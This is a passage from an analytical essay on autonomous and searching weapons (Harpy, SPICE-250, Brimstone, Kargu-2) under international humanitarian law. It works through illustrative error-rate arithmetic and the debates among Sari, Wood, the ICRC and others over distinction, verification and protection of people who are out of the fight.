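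IAI's other products roughly fit Sari's argument. Harop finds targets with a camera and can hunt for tanks, command posts and supply depots, but IAI's *HAROP* (2025) describes a remote operator who supervises it and can call off the attack. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a smaller weapon with both a camera and a radar seeker, automatic search and engagement of "targets of all types", and a "Man in the Loop" feature to avoid collateral damage. Only the weapon that looks solely for radars is "fully autonomous". This may reflect confidence in the radar match, but customers might also want a person involved with the camera-equipped weapons because the camera gives that person images to look at.

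### The freely searching bomb is a constructed case

Sari's comparison holds only if the SPICE-250 looks for its own targets, but Rafael says the pilot assigns them in normal use. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250* (Valpolini, 2019), the pilot selects a type of target during the flight and allocates a target to each bomb. The bombs fly to the vicinity, use target recognition as they approach, and home in on their assigned targets, with or without further human involvement.

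For analysis, Sari assumes a more capable bomb modelled on the SPICE-250, and calls it an ideal type. It searches an area for two kinds of target, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, whose locations are unknown. It classifies what it finds, ranks the matches, chooses among them and follows the chosen object until impact.

The assumption is plausible. C4ISRNET asked whether the bomb would pick a secondary target if it could not find the one a person had selected. Weiss replied that this depended on the user's policies and rules of engagement. The outlet added that an upgrade might eventually include automatic selection of a secondary target if customers wanted it. A change of policy and software could therefore allow a bomb that looks for an assigned target to accept a substitute.

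Defense Advancement's *Rafael Extends SPICE 250 Air-to-surface Munition Range with New Turbojet Engine* reports that either the pilot or automated mission planning can set each weapon's target type and location for the longer-range, jet-powered version of the bomb. The bomb receives an assigned target in both cases, but the amount of human judgement behind the assignment depends on how the planning works.

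Sari is also cautious about the claim that the bomb "learns". If a weapon changed its own target profile or match threshold, it would no longer simply be applying a decision people had made. According to Rafael's announcement, the learning happens "ahead of the strike", and Weiss spoke of using recordings from earlier launches for later updates. Neither account describes a bomb that changes its profile in flight.

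### Brimstone and its laser

Britain had developed a missile that could search for vehicles long before the SPICE-250 appeared. In 1982 the Royal Air Force asked for an autonomous anti-armour missile that would work in any weather, and Brimstone entered service in 2005. According to CSIS, the pilot could designate a target for the original version before firing, or the missile could fly to a programmed area, known as a "kill box", where its radar produced detailed images and its software searched for vehicles to attack.

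In 2007 the air force urgently requested a laser seeker and better software. The resulting Dual Mode Brimstone entered service in 2008 and can follow a laser spot that somebody holds on the target. It kept the radar, which can take over against fast vehicles that are hard to follow with a laser.

British rules of engagement may have kept the original missile out of use in Afghanistan by requiring a person in the loop. This is a common explanation, but these sources support it only in part. MBDA's sales sheet *Brimstone* (2018) advertises operator control "to meet restrictive rules of engagement" but does not mention Afghanistan. CSIS gives no reason for the 2007 request, and lists Afghanistan among the places where the air force used the original version. It also dates the first combat firing of any Brimstone to June 2009, in Afghanistan, after the laser version had arrived.

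A strike in Libya shows why the laser was useful, whatever the reason for adding it. On 1 September 2011 a British aircraft fired a Brimstone at a fast-moving pick-up truck on which someone had seen a large rocket pod. The pod made the truck a target, but a search for vehicles of that size and shape could have matched many other trucks.

CSIS gives Brimstone a hit rate of over 98 per cent in Libya. This figure does not measure how well the missile chooses its own targets, because crews had picked out many of the targets before firing. Brimstone has kept its self-searching mode. The RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* describes a missile that can identify its own target on a busy battlefield, and MBDA's *Brimstone* (2025) lists a fire-and-forget mode alongside the laser modes.

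### Holding a target and choosing one

Much of what manufacturers sell as AI targeting helps a weapon track a target that a person has already chosen. The software has to determine whether an object in the current image is the same one as in the previous image. In a weapon that selects its own targets, the software has to determine whether a newly detected object belongs to the target class. Tracking can also fail, for instance if the lock slips from a tank to a passing bus, but a person has at least looked at the tank. The ICRC does not count locking on to a pre-defined target as autonomy in selecting targets.

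The boundary is not always clear. Sari notes that some missiles lock on only after launch, to a target the operator expects them to find. If the operator widens the search to accept any member of a class, the same missile begins to select targets. A SPICE-250 that has been assigned a target lies in between, since it has to find that target again by type when it arrives. If the assigned lorry has driven off and a similar one has parked nearby, the assignment alone may not prevent the weapon from attacking the wrong lorry.

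In Ukraine, radio jamming often cuts the link between a small attack drone and its pilot during the final approach, so both armies have fitted some drones with software that takes over once the pilot has marked a target. This use of image recognition, which leaves the choice of target with the pilot, is well established in combat.

Evidence that drones there choose their own targets is much weaker. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could use AI to search for and select targets by itself. Investigators who recover such a drone can identify its computer and perhaps its software, but they would find it much harder to show that the software, and not a pilot, selected the target in a particular strike. Film of the explosion would look the same in either case.

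The SPICE-250's combat record has a similar gap. Rafael said in 2019 that target recognition was ready for delivery. The following year, FlightGlobal's *Rafael’s latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence* quoted Weiss calling the bomb "the first AI [artificial intelligence] weapon", but reported that it was not yet operational. Defence Industry Europe's *IAF employs Rafael’s weapon systems for precision strikes against Hamas* later described the Israeli Air Force using SPICE bombs "in huge numbers" in Gaza. That description covers the whole family, including larger bombs that can find fixed targets by scene matching, so it doesn't establish whether or how often anyone used learned recognition.

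An older report from Libya has influenced this debate more than its evidence supports. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts described the use of Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions against retreating forces a year earlier, and credited the weapon with a true "fire, forget and find" capability. That phrase describes what the weapon can do and does not establish that it chose its targets on that occasion, although many people took the report as the first known case of a drone finding and attacking people on its own. Sari adds that the account, even taken at face value, does not show that the drone carried out the whole process of developing and validating a target.

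Harpy, which recognises radars by their signals, is therefore still the best-documented weapon that selects its own targets. The ICRC sees armed forces moving towards using such weapons against a broader range of targets and in more situations, and names loitering munitions as an example. For weapons that use cameras and learned profiles, public evidence of this shift so far comes more from sales material than from accounts of particular strikes.

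## Error rates, the share of civilians present, and what distinction requires

Even if manufacturers published reliable error rates for learned target recognition, a commander could not tell from them alone how many strikes would hit the wrong thing. That also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among the objects a sensor scans. A weapon that rarely mistakes a lorry for a tank can still hit several lorries if it searches a busy road.

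### Working out the share of correct strikes

Suppose an armed force sends munitions to search an area that contains T real targets and C civilian lookalikes, meaning civilian objects that the sensor might confuse with targets. Let p be the chance that a munition fires at a target it meets, and q the chance that it fires at a lookalike. If there are enough munitions to fire at every match, they will on average hit T·p targets and C·q lookalikes. The share of strikes that hit real targets is therefore:

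T·p / (T·p + C·q)

The figures in this example are invented. The munitions encounter 10 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian lorries. They fire at 95 per cent of the armoured vehicles and 2 per cent of the lorries, so p is 0.95 and q is 0.02. Over many such searches, they would hit an average of 9.5 armoured vehicles and 4 lorries, and about 70 per cent of the strikes would be correct. With the same sensor and software but only 2 lorries on the road, over 99 per cent would be correct.

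A commander might take the 2 per cent figure to mean that 98 per cent of strikes will be correct. But it says how often a lorry triggers the weapon, not how often the thing that triggered it was a lorry. The difference is easier to see if the formula is rearranged as the number of correct strikes for each wrong one:

(T / C) × (p / q)

The first fraction describes the place and the second describes the weapon. In the example, the weapon is 47.5 times as likely to fire at an armoured vehicle as at a lorry. But there are 20 lorries for every armoured vehicle, so it makes fewer than 2.4 correct strikes for each wrong one. For 99 per cent of strikes on the busy road to be correct without changing p, engineers would have to reduce q from one lorry in 50 to about one in 2,000.

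They could also set a stricter threshold for a match. Suppose this lowers p to 0.70 and q to 0.005. On the busy road, 87.5 per cent of strikes would then be correct, but the munitions would miss three of the ten armoured vehicles.

| Invented case | Armoured vehicles hit | Armoured vehicles missed | Lorries hit | Share of strikes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lorries, ordinary threshold | 9.5 | 0.5 | 4 | About 70% |
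| 2 lorries, ordinary threshold | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | Over 99% |
| 200 lorries, strict threshold | 7 | 3 | 1 | 87.5% |

A second search might find some of the missed vehicles. Two searches at the strict threshold would together hit about 9.1 armoured vehicles and 2 lorries. One search at the ordinary threshold would hit slightly more armoured vehicles and twice as many lorries. But this assumes that the second search's errors are independent of the first's. If the first missed a tank because it stood under trees, the second will probably miss it too.

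An average error rate can also hide which civilians are in danger. Suppose 190 of the 200 lorries never trigger the weapon, and the other 10 are fuel tankers that trigger it 40 per cent of the time. The average is still 2 per cent, but each tanker driver faces twenty times that risk. A commander who relied on the average near an oil depot would badly underestimate the number of wrong strikes.

### Research on wide-area search munitions

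US Air Force researchers studied this problem for experimental munitions that would search a large area and attack vehicles without an operator choosing each one. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, defined a false-target attack rate as the density of lookalikes in an area multiplied by the chance of attacking one of them. This is C·q per unit of area. He reported that earlier analyses had found that this rate mattered most to whether such munitions succeed.

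The rate depends on the target and the terrain as well as the sensor. Jacques expected it to be much lower in a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than in a search for a command van around a motorway junction. The junction would have far more vehicles that resemble the target.

Each of these munitions can attack only once. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) derives the chance that one will attack a real target when targets and lookalikes are scattered at random. That chance equals the formula above, with densities in place of T and C, multiplied by the chance that the munition attacks anything at all. The formula therefore gives the chance that, if a single munition attacks, its target is real.

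Jacques also found that errors tend to repeat. If one munition has wrongly identified an object as a target, a second munition that encounters the same object is more likely than usual to make the same mistake, because the object probably belongs to a type the sensor often misidentifies. The second munition is therefore not an independent check on the first. In the invented example, a second search would endanger the same ten tankers.

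These results come from mathematical models and simulations, not from combat. Real traffic is not scattered at random, because civilians who flee a battle often use the same roads as the armies, so lookalikes may be densest where the targets are. The Air Force rate does not measure civilian harm, because a false target can be anything that might fool the recognition software.

The researchers' main concern was military effectiveness, since a munition that hits a lorry can no longer hit a tank. This gives an armed force its own reason to avoid false attacks, but that reason is not always equally strong. In Jacques's model, false attacks reduced the chance of success much less when the area contained many valid targets than when it contained one, although a lorry under the sensor is in just as much danger in both cases.

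### When the targets leave

An anti-vehicle mine that fires under anything heavy is an extreme case because its p and q are nearly equal. The formula then reduces to approximately T / (T + C), the military share of the heavy traffic. On the invented busy road, fewer than 5 per cent of detonations would be under armoured vehicles. A threshold such as the 150 kg that experts discussed in Geneva removes most people on foot from C, but not lorries or tractors.

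When the fighting moves on, T falls to zero, and so does the share of correct strikes. Every detonation is then a false positive, although the fuze works as it did during the battle. C may also rise, as it did in north-western Cambodia when farmers bought tractors.

A small error rate also matters more the longer a weapon stays active. Suppose a mine has a one in 1,000 chance of firing each time a tractor passes over it, and ten tractors pass every day. If the passes are independent, the mine has a 26 per cent chance of firing within 30 days and a 97 per cent chance within a year. A submunition with the same error rate that scans three tractors in a few seconds has a 0.3 per cent chance of hitting one.

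So a figure for accuracy describes a weapon in a particular setting. Nathan Wood, who works on the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, makes a similar argument about reliability in general in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024). A rifle that hardly ever jams in a laboratory may jam often in a sandy desert, though less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. Wood concludes that testers have to assess a weapon's reliability for a given task, place and user, because no single score from 0 to 1 can describe it.

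Wood also separates reliability from good results. An anti-radiation missile generally homes on the strongest radio source in its field of view and cannot tell a civilian source from a military one. If someone fires it where both are present, it may "predictably misbehave". Wood blames the user for this, because the missile has done what anyone who understood it would expect.

### Does a wrong strike breach the rule of distinction?

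Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that such errors make the weapons unlawful. IHL forbids attacks on civilian objects, and a weapon that mistakes a civilian lorry for a tank attacks one. In their view, anyone who uses the weapon knowing that this will sometimes happen breaks the law.

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood rejects the second step. He argues that the rule binds people and concerns what they direct attacks at and how much care they take. In law an attack is an act, and a machine does not act but carries out a process that a person started, much as a shell follows its path after a gunner fires it. Bombs cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but nobody thinks this alone makes them unlawful.

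One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon in an area with heavy construction vehicles, some of which it may strike by mistake. He thinks this could make a particular use unlawful, but the use might still be lawful if, for example, destroying the enemy's armour was critical, the weapon was the most discriminating one available, and the risk to civilians was not excessive compared with the military advantage.

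Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city. It usually has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries, and an office building stands next door. He stipulates that up to 20 civilian deaths would not be excessive. The attacker can drop a guided bomb that will kill everyone in the headquarters, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone will kill the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

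One might object that the drone picks those civilians out, whereas the bomb kills them only because they are near a target. Wood replies that the attacker directs both weapons at the same headquarters and foresees civilian deaths either way. He also questions who would break the rule, and when, since the drone is not an agent and the commander has aimed at a military objective. Because the drone should kill fewer civilians, he concludes that the duty to minimise harm may even require using it, unless the attacker needs to save it for another mission.

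Wood acknowledges that some scholars, and by his account the International Criminal Court, would find that using the bomb breaches distinction, because destroying the headquarters is certain to kill the civilians inside. He objects that armies would benefit under this view from putting civilians in their military buildings.

Wood's comparison is persuasive for the headquarters, largely because the building is itself a lawful target. By contrast, the commander could not lawfully bomb the whole busy road to destroy ten armoured vehicles spread along it, because IHL prohibits treating separate military objectives among concentrations of civilians as a single target. Doing less harm than such a bombardment would not make a searching weapon lawful.

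Harm to the lorries is also harder to describe as incidental. As Sari points out, the proportionality rule applies only to attacks directed against military objectives. The cleaner's death is incidental because the attack is directed against a headquarters. When a munition hits a lorry two kilometres from the armoured vehicles instead of hitting one of them, the harm is incidental only if the whole search counts as one attack.

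### One attack or many

The ICRC agrees with Wood that a person always makes the decision to attack, but it treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and strikes something as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. It finds support in the 1996 mine protocol, under which someone laying a mine must follow several rules that usually govern attacks. The ICRC acknowledges that views on this differ.

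The disagreement matters a great deal on the busy road. If the search is one attack, as Wood's reasoning about construction vehicles suggests, the commander can weigh the four lorries against the nine or ten armoured vehicles. If each strike is an attack, four attacks will hit civilian objects, and hitting armoured vehicles elsewhere on the road cannot make up for them. The ICRC says the commander must ensure that every possible strike complies with IHL, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active.

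The ICRC applies that standard to reasonably foreseeable changes, and calls an attack indiscriminate if civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected" to trigger the weapon. An attack on the busy road clearly fails this test. An attack on the quiet road probably passes, even though the munitions have about a 4 per cent chance of hitting at least one of the two lorries. A literal reading of the standard would forbid even that risk, and so would rule out almost any weapon of this kind. The ICRC does not say how small a chance has to be before a commander may disregard it.

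The ICRC's reading seems better for a weapon that searches a wide area, because the driver of a distant lorry is endangered only by the weapon's mistake, not by being near a military objective. Wood's reading works better when the search area is itself a military objective, such as a headquarters or an enemy trench.

They disagree less about a commander who does not know what will trigger the weapon. The ICRC considers such use indiscriminate and compares it to blind firing. If the commander on the busy road knows only that q lies between 0.001 and 0.1, the formula gives a share of correct strikes anywhere from 98 to 32 per cent. The expected number of lorries hit could be anywhere from 0.2 to 20, so nobody could judge whether that harm was acceptable.

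Wood also expects commanders to know what a weapon does badly, whether it is likely to strike civilians, and in which situations. A less predictable weapon would have fewer lawful uses. But he emphasises the "Rendulic rule", a principle from a war crimes trial after the Second World War that commanders should be judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander might therefore be blameless if testers had reported only that the weapon attacks tanks, but one who never asked what else it attacks would be harder to excuse.

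### Whether the law requires a particular accuracy

IHL sets no maximum error rate for recognising targets. Additional Protocol I uses words such as "feasible" and "excessive", and the numerical limits in the 1996 mine protocol concern how long mines stay live. The ICRC calls a weapon's reliability and accuracy critical to whether it is lawful, but gives no figure. It also argues that no quantitative formula can fully capture the legal definitions of a combatant or a military objective.

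Additional Protocol I also does not specify how much doubt triggers its presumption of civilian status, which covers objects normally used by civilians as well as people. Any given strike on the busy road has a 30 per cent chance of hitting an ordinary lorry. Few people would approve of a soldier who fired at a vehicle while thinking there was that much chance it was a lorry, at least if the soldier could have waited and looked again.

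The presumption makes the two kinds of error unequal in law. Not firing at a lawful target does not breach the rule of distinction, but hitting a civilian may. For civil wars in which fighters wear no uniform, Wood therefore suggests that an autonomous weapon could be limited to firing at people visibly using weapons against those it is meant to protect. This strict threshold would disadvantage the attacker, because the weapon would not fire at a lookout or someone directing mortar fire by telephone, who may also be lawful targets.

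States could agree on a numerical limit, but they would have to decide what it measured. A limit on q would be the same for the busy road and the quiet road. A minimum share of correct strikes would take account of the traffic but could give perverse results. If the minimum were 95 per cent, an operation that hit 1,000 tanks and 40 lorries would pass, while one that hit a single tank with a 10 per cent risk of also hitting a lorry would fail. A limit on the expected number of civilian casualties would be closer to what the law is meant to prevent, but someone would have to estimate how many civilians were in the area.

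The ICRC instead proposes limits on where and how armed forces use these weapons. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, should keep q low. Keeping the weapons away from civilians brings C close to zero. A short active life makes it less likely that the targets will have left. Outsiders could check some of these limits more easily than an error rate that only the manufacturer has measured. But a ban on use wherever civilians are present would also prohibit use on the quiet road, where the expected harm is small and the military gain may be large.

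The law sets no maximum for the chance of a false attack, so someone else has to choose one. Kish and colleagues looked for the threshold at which a weapon would hit the most targets while keeping that chance below a maximum, which they left to "the designer or mission planner". They considered a low chance of false attacks crucial to making autonomous weapons acceptable to the people who would use them. Acceptability to users is a useful check, but users may accept a different maximum from the one the people on the road would choose.

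Maciek Zając argues in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* that advocates of a ban have not yet made their case. He nevertheless suspects that many designs built with machine learning will fail proper reliability tests, and thinks it possible that for a time none will pass. He expects that such failures may lead arms manufacturers and interested armed forces to press for lower requirements.

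### Human performance as a standard

People also misidentify targets, so demanding more of a machine may seem unfair. Wood suggests that a weapon that recognises uniforms should do so about as well as a human combatant in a similar situation. The situation matters because the law does not require everyone to know the same things. A soldier clearing a trench can see and hear that an enemy is badly wounded, but the pilot of a fast aircraft usually cannot. Wood argues that a method of attack is not illegal merely because it makes an enemy's condition hard to determine.

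This could reward an army for choosing weapons that detect less. Wood limits the danger by insisting that combatants must still determine an enemy's condition as far as they can. He also accepts that nobody may use a weapon that would guarantee the death of every enemy combatant. An autonomous weapon would need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, or its users would have to avoid the problem, for example by using it for a single strike.

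A weapon that made errors as often as the average soldier would not necessarily do the same amount of harm. Soldiers make different mistakes from one another, whereas every copy of a weapon has the same target profile and may fail on the same kind of vehicle. Armed forces might also use the weapon much more often. Suppose soldiers wrongly fire at 2 per cent of the lorries they meet and the weapon at only 1 per cent. If the armed force sends the weapon along ten times as many roads with similar traffic, the weapon will wrongly fire at five times as many lorries as the soldiers would.

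Another difference is that a soldier's honest mistake is unexpected, while a commander who knows q can predict roughly how many lorries the weapon will hit. This difference is smaller than it looks, since a general who sends out thousands of soldiers also knows that some will shoot the wrong people. Unlike the weapon, though, each of those soldiers has a legal duty to hold fire in case of doubt.

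In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood proposes comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones, rather than machines with people. This fits the law better, because the duty to take precautions already requires an attacker to choose among the available means with a view to minimising civilian harm. The result depends heavily on which alternatives the attacker considers. The drone in Wood's example compares well with a bomb that destroys the whole headquarters, but might compare less well with a drone whose operator can tell a mop from a rifle.

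The ICRC applies the same duty more strictly. It argues that an autonomous weapon's limits do not excuse attackers for omitting a precaution they could have taken with a different weapon. If a commander on the busy road has guided missiles whose operators can look at each vehicle before firing, the duty may require using those instead.

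## Verifying a target that no person has seen

International humanitarian law requires attackers to verify what they attack. A missile operator can look at a vehicle and check what it is before firing, but a commander who releases a searching weapon knows only what kind of vehicle it will search for. Lawyers disagree about how anyone can verify a target that no person has seen, and the problem is hardest when the target is a human being.

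### What the duty requires

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection, and that no other rule in the protocol prohibits attacking it. The word "feasible" was a compromise. Sari recounts that one draft would have required attackers to ensure that they had identified each target correctly. Britain objected that such an absolute obligation was unrealistic. Under the final text, an attacker who takes every practicable step and still hits a civilian lorry has not broken this particular rule.

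What is practicable depends partly on how much danger the attacker's own troops would face in gathering more information, and on what else the reconnaissance aircraft have to do. Governments also differ on how sure an attacker must be. Norway's manual requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. On the busy road in the earlier example, where about 70 per cent of strikes would be correct, a searching weapon might meet Norway's standard but probably not France's.

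*Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) rejects a single threshold of certainty, partly because armed forces don't choose targets that way. Sari agrees, and thinks the required certainty should depend on the military advantage and the risk posed by a mistake. This is hard to apply to a weapon with one preset match threshold. A soldier can demand more certainty about a parked vehicle than about one that seems ready to fire, but the weapon applies the same threshold to both unless someone has programmed it otherwise.

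The duty to verify applies to the particular person or object that the attacker will strike. In the trial of Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the international court looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeals judges refused to treat attacks as lawful merely because of the kind of zone in which they took place, and insisted on deciding case by case.

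In planned attacks, armed forces usually meet the duty to verify targets in stages. In NATO's procedure, staff collect intelligence on a possible target in a folder, check its quality and decide whether the target is lawful. A commander then approves the attack, which may take place weeks later. Just before the strike, someone confirms that the object in view is the one in the folder. A searching weapon carries a description of a type of target rather than a particular object, and makes that last check itself.

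### The ICRC's answer: assess every possible strike in advance

The ICRC argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, because states and armed groups can act only through people. An autonomous weapon runs without human involvement after activation, so the ICRC concludes that its users must make their legal assessments before activating it.

This is why it tells commanders to assess every possible strike, over the whole area and period of operation, allowing for foreseeable changes. Nobody could do this for a weapon that searches a province for a month and attacks any large vehicle. The ICRC's proposed limits, including one on the number of strikes, should leave few enough outcomes for a person to assess.

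How long such an assessment stays valid is unsettled. In 2021 SIPRI found that governments had not stated detailed positions. Most seemed to think that the assessment must be made closer to the use of force when the surroundings are more changeable and civilians are more likely to be present. SIPRI also raises the case of a weapon activated far from the area it will search. It may endanger nobody in that area until it arrives, which could be a reason to treat the attack as starting later than activation. If the flight takes an hour and the user can still recall the weapon, relying on an hour-old assessment seems hard to defend.

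The ICRC says that attackers must keep their information current up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. This is a difficulty for sensor-triggered weapons, because an assessment made at activation works much like an instruction given in advance. To address this, the ICRC asks for weapons that a user can monitor and switch off. Failing that, it asks for weapons that destroy or disable themselves once they have served their purpose, which limits how long an outdated assessment can do harm but does not update it.

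Some governments go further and infer from the duty of "constant care" that a person must supervise the weapon throughout. Others reply that this could outlaw ordinary fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody can recall after launch.

### Sari's answer: the duty continues after launch

Sari divides verification into four elements:

- gathering information about a possible target and its surroundings;
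- assessing how reliable that information is;
- legal characterization, which means deciding whether the target is a military objective;
- individuation, or singling out the target, which means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that the earlier steps concerned.

Before launch, people can decide that enemy rocket launchers are military objectives, but not that a particular object is a launcher, because the weapon has not found one yet. Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet the duty to verify targets at activation. The duty continues while the weapon searches, and the weapon performs part of it.

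Sari argues that if only people may make the legal determinations, and one of these cannot be made until the weapon has found something, then no autonomous weapon could comply with the law. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion because they think automated systems cannot exercise the discretion that IHL requires. The ICRC does not, since it proposes to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In Sari's view, the ICRC therefore has to give up the claim that people can never delegate legal assessments to a machine.

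That conclusion seems hasty, because a person can sometimes verify a whole group without knowing which member will matter. A teacher who checks that every child on a coach has a signed permission form knows that the first child to get off has one. Similarly, a commander who knows that the only things in an area that could trigger the weapon are working enemy launchers has arguably verified whichever one it strikes. But this holds only if nothing else that could trigger the weapon can enter the area. Sari's objection is much stronger on open ground, where other vehicles come and go.

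### A launcher and a lorry

Suppose a commander learns that enemy rocket launchers have moved into a valley. At noon the commander releases a weapon that will search the valley for an hour, using a camera and a target profile for that type of launcher. At 12.40 the weapon detects a civilian lorry whose load of long steel pipes makes its outline resemble a launcher's.

The ICRC would mainly ask what the commander could have foreseen at noon. If lorries regularly took pipes through the valley to a building site, and nothing suggested that the weapon would ignore them, the commander should not have released it. If the valley had been closed and empty for days, a careful commander might not have expected the lorry. Hitting it would then be a terrible mistake but not necessarily a breach.

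Sari's division shows more precisely where the mistake would occur.

| Element | Before launch | At 12.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff learn that launchers are in the valley | The camera records the lorry |
| Assessing reliability | Staff check the intelligence and set the match threshold | The weapon compares the match with the threshold |
| Legal characterization | Lawyers and commanders decide that enemy launchers are military objectives | Nobody repeats this step |
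| Individuation | Impossible, because there is no object yet | The weapon treats the lorry as a launcher, or does not |

The lawyers were right about launchers, but their decision does not apply to the lorry. If the weapon fires at the lorry, the error is in identifying the individual target. Whether anyone has broken the law then depends on whether the people responsible did everything feasible, including choosing a weapon that could identify individual targets well enough.

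The two approaches often lead to the same decision at noon. If the weapon is likely to mistake the lorry for a launcher, both weigh against releasing it onto a road full of such lorries. They differ more about what happens afterwards. If the weapon can send back a picture, and a person could recognise the pipes in time, then on Sari's reading checking the picture is part of a duty that still applies. The ICRC would also want someone to be able to stop the strike, but as a safeguard for an assessment that should already have been complete.

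A launcher parked beside a farmhouse can raise a further problem even if the weapon identifies it correctly. Sari argues that nobody can judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive until the weapon has chosen a target, because the harm depends on the target's surroundings. This leaves three options. The weapon can send information to a person, which takes time. It can make the judgement itself, which Sari considers beyond current AI. Or it can hold fire whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects nearby, which would make it much less useful because there are few places where a launcher could hide without something civilian near it.

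The ICRC wants the commander to weigh that harm before launch, as with the radar beside a hospital. It accepts that an attacker may judge the military advantage of several strikes together if they belong to one concerted attack, for example on an air-defence system. Otherwise, each strike's own military advantage must justify the expected harm.

### Why requisitioned lorries are harder than launchers

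Rocket launchers are military objectives by nature, so lawyers can do most of the legal assessment before the weapon is launched, and the weapon mainly has to recognise a launcher. Exceptions such as wrecked launchers are fairly rare, and a sensor might detect some of them.

If the enemy has requisitioned some lorries to bring up rockets, the commander may want the weapon to destroy those too. These lorries are military objectives only because of how they are used, so recognising a lorry's model would not establish whether it was a lawful target. In Sari's terms, legal characterization can no longer be finished in advance, because it depends on facts about each lorry at the moment of the strike.

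In cases of doubt, the presumption of civilian status protects an ordinary lorry but not a rocket launcher. The ICRC accepts some advance classification of objects that are military by nature, but does not accept sweeping classification of other objects. The governments and experts whom SIPRI consulted similarly thought that a military base would probably allow more reliance on technical indicators than a bridge, or a school that soldiers had turned into a headquarters.

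A commander might try to get around this by using location. Some states presume that anything inside a defined area of heavy fighting, sometimes called a "kill box", is a lawful target. That would let the weapon attack any lorry in the valley. SIPRI notes that IHL does not explicitly forbid using indicators such as location, but that relying on them alone is arguably not enough. The judges in the Milošević case had rejected similar reasoning about zones. Location can still be good evidence, since a lorry driving from an ammunition dump to a firing position is much more suspicious than one on a village street, but somebody has to know that no civilian uses the same track.

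### Soldiers who surrender, soldiers who are wounded and civilians who fight

A uniformed soldier belongs to the armed forces as openly as a tank does, but can become *hors de combat* in a moment. The soldier is then protected from attack, but only while neither fighting nor trying to escape.

A soldier must clearly express an intention to surrender, but there is no single agreed way to do so, as the disagreement over white flags shows. Wounds matter only if they leave the soldier defenceless. A soldier with a broken leg may still be firing a machine gun, while one with no visible injury may be unconscious. A heat sensor can detect that a body is lying still, but stillness doesn't distinguish an incapacitated soldier from a sniper.

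For civilians, the test is direct participation in hostilities, which depends on their conduct, their intention and what their actions will cause. In a 2019 paper for Article 36, Maya Brehm argues that detecting a gun would not be enough to make someone a target, even combined with clothing, gestures, height and location. A farmer may carry a rifle to guard livestock. Some states nevertheless consider traits such as age, gender, height and gait legitimate aids in telling fighters from civilians.

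Brehm's main example is the "signature strike", a drone attack on men whose behaviour fits a pattern associated with terrorism but whose identities are unknown. Critics say the categories used in these strikes put civilian men of military age at greater risk. People took part in every one of those decisions, so automation was not at fault. But a weapon that used the same traits as its target profile would repeat the error, and no person would be there to notice, for example, that the men were attending a wedding.

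These cases vary so much that the ICRC doubts a stored profile could cover every sign of protection. Users also cannot assess a person's status beforehand when they do not know who will trigger the weapon. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations, and it has called for a ban on them. It adds that if the weapons cannot recognise people who are out of the fight, sending them out in swarms could amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which IHL prohibits.

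Part of this argument is weaker against learned target recognition, because a learned profile does not need a complete list of gestures and can respond to ones that resemble its examples. But a gesture's meaning may depend on information that is not in the image. If two local commanders have just agreed a truce by radio, soldiers walking towards the enemy line are no longer attacking, though they may look exactly as they did an hour before.

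Restricting weapons to vehicles reduces this problem but does not remove it. Brehm quotes the ICRC's observation that weapons aimed at objects can kill the people inside them. A weapon that recognises tanks very well may not detect that a tank's crew is climbing out with their hands up.

### Empty areas and calmer judgement

One reply is to use these weapons only where there are no civilians, as the ICRC proposes for those it would still allow. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law whom Sari cites, thinks autonomous attack decisions are unlikely to comply with the targeting rules for the foreseeable future except in such unusual places. This restriction works well for ships at sea and avoids the case of the pipe lorry in the valley. But as Moyes pointed out, it does not protect a wounded soldier.

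Brehm also worries that armies will come to expect people inside such an area to show that they are not targets, the same reversal that Moyes saw in lists of protected signs. The ICRC's proposal raises this worry too, but so do the fences and warnings around minefields, which have surely saved lives. Much depends on whether the people inside can leave, because some may remain after an order to evacuate.

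Another reply is that machines may judge better than people. In a 2020 paper that SIPRI quotes, Russia argued that autonomous weapons remove risks caused by an operator's mental or physical state, and so make unintentional attacks on civilians less likely. This argument has some merit. A frightened soldier may shoot at a movement that turns out to be a child. The user of a machine can set it to wait for a clearer view, because it has no life to lose.

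Russia's argument is a prediction, and the passage gives no test results to support it. Its list of human risks also includes an operator's "ethical, religious or moral attitudes". Those attitudes can lead a soldier to refuse to kill as well as to kill the wrong person. Human Rights Watch argues that the principle of humanity requires compassion, which a machine lacks. Others answer that a weapon without feelings could still protect people better by being more precise and controlled.

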